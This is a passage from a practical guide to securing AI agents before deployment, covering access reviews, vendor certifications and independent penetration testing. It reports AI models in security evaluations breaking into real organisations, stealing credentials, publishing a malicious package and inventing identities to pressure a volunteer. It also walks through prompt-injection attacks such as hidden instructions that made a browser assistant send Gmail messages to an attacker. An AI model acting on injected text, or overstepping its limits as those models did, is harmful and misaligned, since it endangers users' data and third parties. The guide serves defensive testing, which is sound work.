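| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, with unvetted components, outdated permission checks or weak separation | A support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up |
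| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on false results, and one picks a malicious tool that compromises another |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action or who is responsible | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the cause |

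The categories overlap, but they help a team notice when it has spent the whole review on prompt injection and has not asked, for instance, who would be responsible for a wrong payment.

The procurement agent described earlier as a confused deputy shows how the checks work together. The company had given it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and had evaluated those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromised one low-risk tool therefore gained all of that access.

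A separate identity wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the agent already had one, and that identity made the attacker's actions look legitimate. Outbound network limits wouldn't have helped much either, because the payments went through the company's own financial system. Better logs might have exposed payments that no employee had requested, but probably only after the money had been sent.

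A permission check on every request to the payment system is the control most likely to have stopped the payments. It has to confirm that the payment matches a purchase order that somebody else approved, because the procurement agent would pass a check that only confirmed it may approve payments. The contract system needs a similar rule, such as letting the agent propose a change but not make it. Narrow credentials would have limited the damage further, since a compromised tool that held only its own short-lived token couldn't have inherited the agent's access to everything else.

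### What the review changes for the support agent

Suppose the company reviews its support agent this way. It already found the first three problems below in the proposal, and it finds the others by checking the settings and doing a trial run. As before, the details are invented.

| Finding | Changed permission | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open all 50,000 customer records | The database opens only the record of the customer who wrote in, and hides staff notes | Request another customer's record with the agent's token |
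| The email tool accepts any recipient | The mail server sends the agent's replies only to the address on file for that customer | Try to email an outside test address |
| Nothing limits the number of refunds | The payment system requires an employee's approval for each refund and stops at $2,000 a day | Submit one refund without approval, then eleven approved refunds of $200 |
| The agent uses a support manager's login, with a token that lasts a year | The agent gets its own account and tokens that expire after 15 minutes | Use a token after 16 minutes |
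| Memory carries over from one ticket to the next | The vendor clears the memory when a ticket closes | Mention a code word in one ticket and ask for it in another |
| The log records refunds but not the emails behind them | Every entry includes the ticket number and the approver | Trace a random refund back to its email |

The limit on recipients also protects customers when an attacker gets around the limit on lookups. An attacker could forge another customer's address and cause the agent to open that customer's record. With both limits in place, the reply goes to the real customer, who already has a right to the information.

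Some risk remains. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox can still get that customer's data. A manipulated email can still produce an embarrassing reply or a false refund request that a busy employee approves. But one hidden instruction can no longer expose all 50,000 records, and refund losses can't exceed $2,000 a day.

With these changes, a customer who writes from a second address or on behalf of a colleague has to wait for a human. The company may therefore earn somewhat less than the $280,000 a year it expected, and it won't know how much less until it tries the restricted agent on real tickets.

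### How access reviews fail

Some reviews cover only the permissions an agent has at launch, so they miss later changes, such as when the agent gains a new tool, its owner changes jobs, or someone adds payroll files to a folder it can read. The six agencies recommend logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges and auditing those changes regularly. Without such a log, it is hard to tell whether a review done in March still applies to the agent running in November.

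Another common mistake is to count instructions in a prompt as controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compared the security rules that developers had written in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the tool's built-in controls. It found that between 84% and 96% of the rules had no matching control. A rule such as "ask before deleting production data" may well influence the agent, but nothing stops the deletion if the agent ignores it.

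Instructions can also disappear without an attack. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set. A reviewer who finds "the agent has instructions not to" in the column for enforced limits should therefore cross it out and treat the path as open.

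Rights that an agent inherits from an employee are harder to spot, because each permission made sense for the person who first had it. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a developer connects an agent using a classic personal access token with broad repository rights. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the developer can access, though the developer may have wanted help with only a single bug. Similarly, a support agent that a manager sets up with their own login inherits the manager's access.

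Old file shares can expose sensitive data even when the agent's account appears to have limited access. Years ago, someone may have shared a folder of salaries or passwords with the whole company, which did little harm because nobody knew where to look. An agent that searches every file it can open may find the folder and quote from it in an answer. Permission checks won't prevent this, because everyone has access to the folder. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Before connecting an agent to shared files, the reviewer should log in with the agent's account and search for words such as "salary", "password" and "confidential".

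## Checking a vendor's certificates and answers

When a vendor runs the agent, the company can test some of the vendor's promises from the outside, such as the promise to clear the support agent's memory after each ticket. For the rest, the company relies on certificates, audit reports and the vendor's answers to its questions.

### Who is responsible for what

Even a company that runs its own agent usually rents the model. OpenAI points out that prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may all go to the model provider, so such a company still has a vendor to check. When a vendor runs the whole agent, it takes over more of the work:

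| Control | If the company runs the agent | If a vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the harness and the machines under it | Company | Vendor |
| Keeping one customer's data apart from another's | Model provider, for the data it receives | Vendor and model provider |
| Protecting the agent's stored credentials | Company | Vendor, if its platform holds them |
| Deciding who may use the agent | Company | Company |
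| Deciding which data and systems it reaches | Company | Company |
| Deciding which actions need approval | Company | Company |
| Checking that the real access matches those decisions | Company | Company |

The buyer can never hand over the last four to the vendor. Even if the vendor guards the support agent's token for the payment system well, the buyer still decides what that token allows.

Other boundaries are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include clarifying who does what among model developers, deployers and users. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 29, 2026. An "SI agent" in a vendor's paperwork is usually an AI agent.) For now, the company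 should settle each row of the table in the contract.

### What each certificate covers

Business software vendors often offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's general controls under rules from the American Institute of CPAs. These controls include who can log in to the vendor's systems and how it approves changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is the one to ask for because it covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover prompt injection or other agent-specific risks.

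The useful parts of a SOC 2 report are easy to skip. The auditor lists the controls that failed and names any subcontractors left out of the examination, which may include the company that runs the model. The report usually also lists controls that customers must have in place for the vendor's own controls to work.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a vendor manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. A certificate shows that the vendor has a process for assessing risk, but not that it assessed this agent well. The buyer can ask for the Statement of Applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises a companion standard that sets rules on competence and conflicts of interest for the bodies that issue these certificates. Auditors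 who understand both management systems and AI are still scarce.

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. According to Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, an auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent has to be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps vendors prepare, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. Two certified vendors may therefore have quite different controls. According to Zeltser, a vendor can meet some requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone.

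The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) for AI programme builds on its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. At Level 1, the vendor assesses itself using the AI-CAIQ questionnaire. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance* (2026) reports that Level 2 requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body and a "Valid-AI-ted" questionnaire, which the alliance's automated tool has graded. The tool can flag answers that lack detail, but it can't check whether detailed answers are true.

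| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | Period | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general security controls | An accounting firm | One date (Type 1) or several months (Type 2) | Whether the agent resists prompt injection or misuses its tools |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the vendor manages AI | A certification body | Three years, with yearly checks | How any particular agent behaves |
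| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the controls around it | AIUC runs the attack tests; an auditor it accredits reviews the controls | Yearly audit, with tests at least every quarter | How the agent behaves with tools, data or settings outside the chosen scope |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor's answers about its controls | The vendor itself | The date of the answers | Whether the answers are true |
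| STAR for AI, Level 2 | How the vendor manages AI, plus its graded answers | A certification body and the alliance's tool | Same as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How any particular agent behaves |

A vendor with several badges on its website may not have passed a separate examination for each, because badges can rest on much the same evidence. Level 2 of STAR for AI includes ISO/IEC 42001. For one control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells the assessor to look for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the general standard for information security.

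The alliance is also preparing an annex on catastrophic risks, such as loss of human oversight. It plans pilot assessments for the first half of 2027 and public registry entries for the second half, so a vendor that advertises the annex now is doing so before the pilots are due to start.

### Who earns money from each scheme

In every scheme with an outside examiner, the vendor pays for the examination and usually picks the examiner. Accounting firms sell SOC 2 reports and certification bodies sell ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and both want the vendor's repeat business. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC audits.

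AIUC has more roles than the organisations behind the other schemes. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Schellman, the first firm it accredited, says AIUC's team also helps vendors find gaps before the audit. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated.

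AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. That is a real incentive, and accounting firms have no equivalent. But it applies only to losses the policy covers, and only to the extent that AIUC pays for them itself. A buyer should ask who carries the risk and whether the policy would pay the buyer or only the vendor.

Much of the available information on AIUC-1 comes from firms that sell related services. Schellman, Sensiba and BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*) offer audits, and Cabahu offers preparation. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but the second level of its programme brings business to firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

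### Why a good certificate can miss the main danger

A certificate covers the vendor's controls, but many leaks and misuses of tools come from how the buyer connects and configures the agent. Of the six problems in the support agent's access review, the vendor was responsible for fixing only the memory and perhaps the log. The other four would have remained even if the vendor had held every certificate in the table.

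Even a test of the agent itself covers only the version the vendor submitted. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. An agent that answers questions from help pages may pass easily, but once a customer connects it to a payment system, it can do things nobody tested. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be wary if the report refers only to "the agent".

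### No official standard fills the gap yet

On February 17, 2026, NIST launched a programme covering industry-led standards for AI agents, open protocols, and research into agent identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Its guidelines will be voluntary. The programme doesn't offer a certificate, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST-certified" for agents is wrong.

NIST's planned control overlays would help buyers most. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system by selecting, changing and adding controls. NIST has proposed five for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. It aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only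 an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until December 18. It should give vendors and testers common names for attacks, but it isn't a standard that an agent can pass or fail.

Agreed audit procedures are missing too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on expert interviews and a workshop where 14 participants scored what the field needs. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. The paper warns that organisations often deploy powerful models without established ways to assess the security risks. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from this recommendation. The protocols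 didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which counts the effort required and how much others are already doing, so buyers probably shouldn't wait for them.

### What certificates are good for

Without certificates, a vendor with 500 customers might have to answer 500 security questionnaires, most of them with the same questions. The AI Controls Matrix maps to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 and NIST's AI risk framework, so a vendor can reuse one set of answers. Fin, which makes customer service agents, argues on its web page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the scheme gives buyers a structured way to check whether anyone has tested for risks such as data leakage. Fin has an interest in saying so, but a small company with no security testers would probably learn more from a good AIUC-1 report than it could find out alone.

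The danger is that people may mistake a certificate for proof of safety. This is especially likely inside the buyer's own company, where the team that wants to launch can point to the logo and ask why the review is still going on. That team's real problem is what the agent can do with the access they have asked for, and a certificate doesn't address that.

A certificate is most useful for shortening the list of questions to ask a vendor. If a recent Type 2 report covers encryption, patching and staff logins, the company can skip those topics and ask about the agent instead.

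### Ten questions for the vendor

| Question | An adequate answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, tools and model versions do your certificates cover? | A dated list that includes the tools the company will use | "Our platform is fully certified" |
| Do you, or your model provider, train on our data? | "No", in the contract, covering logs and user feedback as well | "We never sell your data" |
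| How long do you keep prompts, tool results and memory? | A period for each, including backups, and a way to delete them | "Only as long as necessary" |
| Which subcontractors receive our data? | A current list with what each one receives, and notice before it changes | "We only work with trusted partners" |
| How will we know when the model, its instructions or its tools change? | Written notice in advance, time to retest, and new tools switched off by default | "We're always improving the product" |
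| May we read your latest security test and threat model? | The report itself, under a confidentiality agreement, with the attacks that worked | "Independent experts test us regularly" |
| Which logs can we have? | Every tool call and approval, exported to the company's own systems | "You can see activity in the dashboard" |
| How do we stop the agent? | A switch the company controls, and a demonstration with work under way | "Contact support and we'll disable it" |
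| How do you separate our data and credentials from other customers'? | An explanation of the design, and an outside test of it | "We use bank-grade encryption" |
| What counts as an incident, and when will you tell us? | A definition that includes prompt injection, a deadline in hours, and a promise to keep the evidence | "We comply with all applicable laws" |

The evasive answers may all be true. For example, a vendor that doesn't sell data may still train on it. A plain "we don't do that yet" is more useful, because the company can then add its own control or remove a tool.

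The law may already require the vendor to do some of what these questions cover. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a company needs the company's permission to use subcontractors. If that permission is general, the vendor must tell the company about any changes in subcontractors so that it can object. The vendor must also delete or return the data when the service ends. OpenAI, which sells agents itself, advises companies to request threat models and past security audits when they take on a vendor. If the vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate, Zeltser suggests also asking for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

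A company needs to ask separately whether it can see the agent's logs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists logs of the agent's actions and outputs among the scheme's requirements, but a vendor could keep such logs and never show them to a customer. If the vendor deletes all logs within a day, a thief has less to steal, but the company also has little to investigate. Exporting the logs to the company's own systems largely solves this problem.

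A vendor's definition of an incident is worth checking because it can limit what the vendor has to report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its practices include keeping evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, and checking that it is contained before the agent resumes, all of which a vendor could promise. But it defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. If a vendor copied that definition into its contract, it wouldn't have to report a successful prompt injection, because an attacker would have directed the agent's actions.

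Sales staff often answer vendor security questionnaires, so the company should ask for evidence on the few answers that matter most and put those answers in the contract. For an agent that can send email or move money, these should include the answers about notice of changes and a working stop switch. Notice matters because a vendor can replace the model overnight, and the company's test results would then no longer apply to the agent it is using.

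### The support agent's vendor

Suppose the vendor of the support agent sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report for January to June 2026, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. The security team finds that the SOC 2 auditor left out the model provider, so it asks for that provider's own report. The AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent that answered questions from help articles but had no refund tool and couldn't look up customer records, the two functions that worry the company most.

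The vendor gives clear answers on training and retention. When asked about model changes, it first says that it's always improving the product. After negotiation it agrees to give 14 days' notice, but it won't let a customer stay on an older model. The company accepts this and plans to retest within those 14 days. The vendor's stop switch goes through its support desk, which is closed at weekends, so the company plans to stop the agent by disabling its account in the company's own directory. It checks that this also stops refunds already in the queue.

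The vendor has no test results for refunds or record lookups, so the company puts both at the top of the list for its independent security test.

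## What an independent security test covers

In an independent security test, the company authorizes people who didn't build the agent and don't gain from its launch to attack it. The access review produced a list of limits that should hold, such as allowing the support agent to open only the record of the customer who wrote in. The testers try to break those limits and look for routes the review missed.

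Firms divide the work differently, but a full test has roughly eight stages, and the company has something to supply at each one:

| Stage | What the testers do | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | Agree on the targets, the harms to look for and the forbidden actions | Written permission from every system's owner; a contact who can stop the test |
| Access | Set up accounts and read the documents | Test accounts and, ideally, the agent's instructions, tool definitions, permissions and code |
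| Mapping | Trace how outside text could lead to a harmful action | The data-flow drawing from the access review; time with the engineers |
| Automated attacks | Run many variations of known attacks | An isolated copy of the agent that resets between runs; a budget for model usage |
| Manual attacks | Build attacks for this particular agent | Someone who knows how staff handle refunds and exceptions |
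| Conventional testing | Attack the logins, interfaces and servers around the agent | Network addresses and cloud settings |
| Report | Document each successful attack and its cause | An owner for every finding |
| Fixes and retest | Repeat the attacks with new variations | The corrected version and a list of changes |

### Setting the scope and giving access

The support agent's vendor runs the harness, so the testers need the vendor's permission as well as the company's. Without it, they may breach a contract or break the law.

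The scope should list harms as well as systems. For the support agent, the testers could try to read another customer's record, send data to an address that isn't on file, or pay a refund that no employee approved. Listing harms leaves the testers free to choose how to attempt them. If the scope were only "test the agent's replies", they might never look at attachments or the refund queue.

The company also has to decide whether it wants to find weaknesses or measure how often they occur. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers attacked agents in a live laboratory for two weeks to establish that serious weaknesses existed, and didn't try to estimate failure rates. Penetration tests usually have the same aim, so a company that wants failure rates has to ask for repeated runs.

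Some testers get only what a customer would see, while others also get the agent's instructions, tool definitions and code. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents. For one test, the team received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack. They didn't strictly need the code, but it sped up the work, and they note that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

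Giving testers more access is usually better, because a real attacker may have months to study the agent and the testers don't. If the company also wants to know what a stranger could discover, one tester can start with only the support email address.

If a vendor refuses to share the agent's instructions, the testers should at least get the tool definitions and the logs of their own test runs. Otherwise they might see that the agent sent a harmless reply to an email but not that it opened the wrong record before writing it.

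### Attacking the agent and the systems around it

The testers draw their own map of the agent and compare it with the company's. If the two differ, they investigate the difference first.

Automation lets testers try many attacks quickly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained as an attacker. It writes an attack, tries it on the target, observes what the target does, then edits the attack and tries again until it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. More attempts lead to more successes, so finding no successful attacks is much weaker evidence of security after ten attempts than after ten thousand. The test report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made.

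In manual attacks, the testers use what they have learned about the company. For example, they might find out how staff treat urgent complaints and then write an email that imitates one.

An independent test should include conventional security testing, which covers everything an attacker could reach without fooling the model. In the second IBM test, the target was a platform on which users build their own chatbots. It had a debugging page that let users run code directly on the server. Any safety training in the model could not prevent this, because the code never went through the model. The testers also found that the server could contact any outside address and that files from one session were still there in later sessions.

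### What the testers try and what counts as a pass

Two lists are useful for checking a test's coverage. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces it. The other list, in OpenAI's guide, gives eight classes of failure and what a company should validate for each. Six items appear on both lists, four only on OWASP's and two only on OpenAI's. The table below applies all twelve to the support agent. The pass conditions for the four OWASP-only items are suggestions.

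| Failure | List | What testers attempt | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or "goal hijack" | Both | Hide instructions in emails, attachments and customer-filled fields | Outside text can't authorise a sensitive action |
| Tool misuse | Both | Combine permitted tools to get an effect nobody approved | Every chain of calls stays within the ticket's task |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Both | Reuse an expired token or one from another ticket | The systems refuse it, and revoking a token works |
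| Supply-chain compromise | Both | Add a new action to a connected tool | The action stays off until someone reviews it |
| Memory and context poisoning | Both | Plant a false fact in one ticket and look for its effect in another | Nothing carries over |
| Runaway or cascading failures | Both | Cause errors that make the agent retry | An enforced limit stops it |
| Unexpected code execution | OWASP | Get the agent to run commands hidden in a file | No code runs outside a sealed environment |
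| Insecure messages between agents | OWASP | Forge a message from another agent | The receiving agent's software rejects it |
| Exploitation of human trust | OWASP | Make the agent give staff a convincing but false reason for a refund | Staff see the original email and enough facts to catch it |
| Rogue agents | OWASP | Set a task that the agent can't finish within its limits | It stops or asks, and the controls block any workaround |
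| Sensitive-data disclosure | OpenAI | Get a record out through an email, link or search | Data reaches only approved destinations |
| Tampering with controls and logs | OpenAI | Use the agent to turn off an alert or edit a log | The controls keep working, and the log shows who tried |

Some rows may not apply. If the support agent never communicates with another agent, the testers can skip the test for forged messages, but they should give the reason in their report.

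OpenAI advises following each attack to the affected system and confirming that a control there limits the outcome. A refusal by the model isn't enough for a pass. If the model keeps refusing, testers can send the forbidden request themselves, as in the access review. They should also check that normal requests still work.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of OWASP's ten risks, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made it possible to steal data through AI assistants. They name none for forged messages, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. A company with a limited budget could reasonably give forged messages and cascading failures lower priority, but not the exploitation of human trust, because the support agent depends on a human approving refunds.

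Testers should also spend some time on ordinary faults. Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent says in TechTarget's *AI agent security* that many teams test an agent only under conditions where everything goes well, and that far fewer test it with ambiguous instructions, failing tools or retry loops.

### Two published tests of real agents

Most test reports stay confidential, but a few testers have published accounts of their work. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test that Perplexity commissioned before it launched Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant can read web pages and act in accounts where the user is logged in.

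The testers divided the system into two zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the agent's sessions. They examined the tools that move data between the two, such as the tools for fetching pages and searching the browser history. An attacker might be able to use these tools to take private data.

In April 2025 the testers built five working attacks. In each one, when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The testers disguised their instructions as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a system message, or a request from the user.

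Trail of Bits made five recommendations. Four are familiar principles, such as threat modelling and least privilege, and the fifth is to build a library of prompt injection techniques and regularly test the system against them. Perplexity's head of security says in the post that the work helped the company close the gaps before launch.

Outside researchers soon found more flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that a month after Comet's debut, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that Comet passed web page text to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. By hiding a command in a Reddit post, they could take over the Perplexity account of a user who asked for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib acknowledge in *Agentic Browser Security* that Brave was building a similar assistant. In October, according to PPC Land, Brave disclosed another attack, which used text too faint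 for a person to notice in screenshots.

The first test had found the right class of problem months earlier. But a company that blocks the attacks in a report may still be open to others of the same kind.

The first IBM test targeted an assistant that fixes bugs when a developer tags a report in a code repository. Eykholt and colleagues considered one attacker who could only read the code and file bug reports, and another who could also change the code. Even the first attacker could do serious damage by hiding instructions in a bug report, using formatting that makes text invisible to a human reader but not to the agent.

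The developers had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but two of those commands had little-known features that could run other programs. The testers used those features to take control of the server, where they found cloud storage holding copies of users' repositories.

Afterwards the testers asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The developers said that anyone who tagged a bug report had consented to "any and all actions" by the agent. They had also relied on the existing cloud monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. These answers may be the most useful part of the paper, since other companies probably make the same assumptions.

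Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, controlling access more finely, checking its inputs and outputs, and logging its internal steps. They reported their findings to the teams responsible but don't describe a retest. Neither publication gives the length of the test or the number of testers, so a buyer can't use them to judge how many days of testing to ask for.

### The report, the fixes and the retest

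For each successful attack, the report should give the steps to reproduce it, the number of attempts, the harm that reached a real control or system, the underlying cause and a suggested fix. It should also list what the testers didn't test. Testers should tell the company about any serious finding immediately, without waiting for the report, because the company may want to switch the agent off that day.

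The cause matters more than the particular attack, since blocking the wording of one malicious email won't stop the next version.

A retest should include the original attack, several variations of it, and some ordinary tasks to check that the fix hasn't broken the agent. The Comet test shows why variations are needed. One of its attacks contained three accidental misspellings, and when the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the fake warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who replayed the corrected version after an update might have concluded that the update worked.

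### What testing firms include and leave out

The service descriptions of five firms differ quite a lot:

| Firm | Work on the agent | Work on surrounding systems | Report | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoreLogic | Isolation, tool connections, memory, trust between agents | Architecture, applications, interfaces | Summary, demonstrated attacks, plan for improvements | Recommendations for follow-up testing |
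| TrustedSec | Mostly manual attacks, including hidden instructions and excessive permissions | Web application and interface links to the model | Findings and their root causes | Not mentioned |
| Schellman | Manual and automated attacks, based on planning sessions with the client | Integrations with the model | Not described | Not mentioned |
| Kroll | Adversarial prompts, plus a survey that the client's developers fill in | A full web application test and a review of cloud settings | Not described | Not mentioned |
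| Zealynx | Follows outside text to tool calls and tests the controls there | Connections to tools | Attack chains, severity, steps to reproduce, fixes | Included |

The details come from KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing*, TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, Schellman's *AI Red Teaming*, Kroll's *AI Security Testing Services* and Zealynx's page on its AI audits. These are sales pages, so the firms may well do more on request.

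The first four firms in the table all cite OWASP's older list, which covers applications built on language models, but none cites its list for agents. KoreLogic still covers many of the same risks as the agent list, using other guidance. None of the four mentions testing whether staff can spot a false refund request or whether the stop switch works. The simplest remedy is to send the twelve-row table with the request for a quote and ask which rows the firm will test.

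Kroll reports that 92% of its AI security tests found a prompt injection weakness, and that 80% of these weaknesses were medium or high risk. Kroll sells such tests, and its clients aren't a random sample of companies. Even so, a buyer whose test finds no prompt injection weakness should ask how thoroughly the testers looked for one.

### Automated tools and human testers

Some toolmakers now promise to replace most of this work. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for the toolmaker Dreadnode, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that their company's tool reduces the job from weeks to hours. A person describes the goals in plain language, and an AI agent picks the attacks, runs them and writes up the results. In their demonstration, the agent ran 674 attacks towards 68 goals in about three hours, and nobody had to write any code.

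That demonstration is weak evidence about testing an agent. The target was Llama Scout, a language model on its own, which had no customer records to leak and could not issue refunds. The goals were to make it produce harmful or biased text. The paper doesn't include timings for human experts on the same task, and it says that a comprehensive assessment takes days.

Dheekonda and colleagues' headline success rate of 85% also looks too high. Their tool classed 253 of the 674 attacks as refusals, so at most 62% can have succeeded even partly. They seem to have reached 85% by counting 152 refusals as low-severity findings. They do warn that automated scoring can misclassify results, and their tool lets a person correct the scores.

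A tool can also save computing by choosing attacks based on what has worked before. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% lower computing costs for a tool that keeps a record of which combinations of attacks have succeeded. That figure matches the difference between the tool's 14 model calls per test case and the 26 used by one simpler method. It excludes 82 calls of preparation, which matter little in a large test. But these attacks were also on models without tools, and computing is only part of the cost of a test.

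Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, came closer to what a company needs. They ran automated attacks on a working research assistant in an isolated environment and published records of more than 10,000 runs, including the intermediate tool calls.

Until recently, people were clearly better at combining weaknesses. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately weak system. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never used a password from one service to enter another, so the paper warns that this model could miss attacks that cross services. The paper also concludes that a single run is not enough, which applies to any automated tool a company buys.

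But that was a small model. Stronger ones can combine weaknesses, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it used stolen credentials to move further into a real company's systems, in an incident described below. Human testers' main advantage now is probably their understanding of the business rather than their technical skill. An automated tool mostly looks for the harms someone has specified, while a person may notice that staff can grant a "goodwill credit" without approval and that it costs as much as a refund. A person can also ask the developers what they had assumed, as Eykholt and colleagues did.

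For the support agent, it makes sense to automate the prompt injection attacks, which have many variations, and to repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model. Human testers can then focus on refunds, approvals and ways to get from one customer's record to another's.

### Checking the test environment first

A test can do harm if its environment is connected to live systems. A careless test of the support agent could send strange emails to customers or pay out real refunds.

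Some of the most experienced testers have made this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network, and that everything was a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests.

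In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model stole credentials from one of them.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly.

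The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found out when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped the tests within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

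In these tests, unlike a company's test of its support agent, the AI was the attacker, its task was to hack something, and the testers had removed some of its safeguards. A support agent is unlikely to attack anyone. But a testing firm that uses an AI attacker is in much the same position as Anthropic and AISI, and any team can be wrong about what its test machines are connected to.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should block internet access by default and verify the block before every test. They should have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision, confirm that the model can complete the task within the rules, and monitor each run live. They should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the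 internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false.

Before the support agent's test begins, somebody should repeat the access review's outbound checks on the test copy and confirm that the customers are invented and the payment system moves no money. During the test, the company's contact needs to be reachable and able to shut everything down.

### Who pays and who sets the scope

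Whoever pays for a test usually has a say in what the testers examine and who reads the results. If the vendor pays, it can choose which version of the agent to submit, as it can for a certificate, and can show customers only a summary. If the company deploying the agent pays, the team that wants to launch it may still try to keep the scope small.

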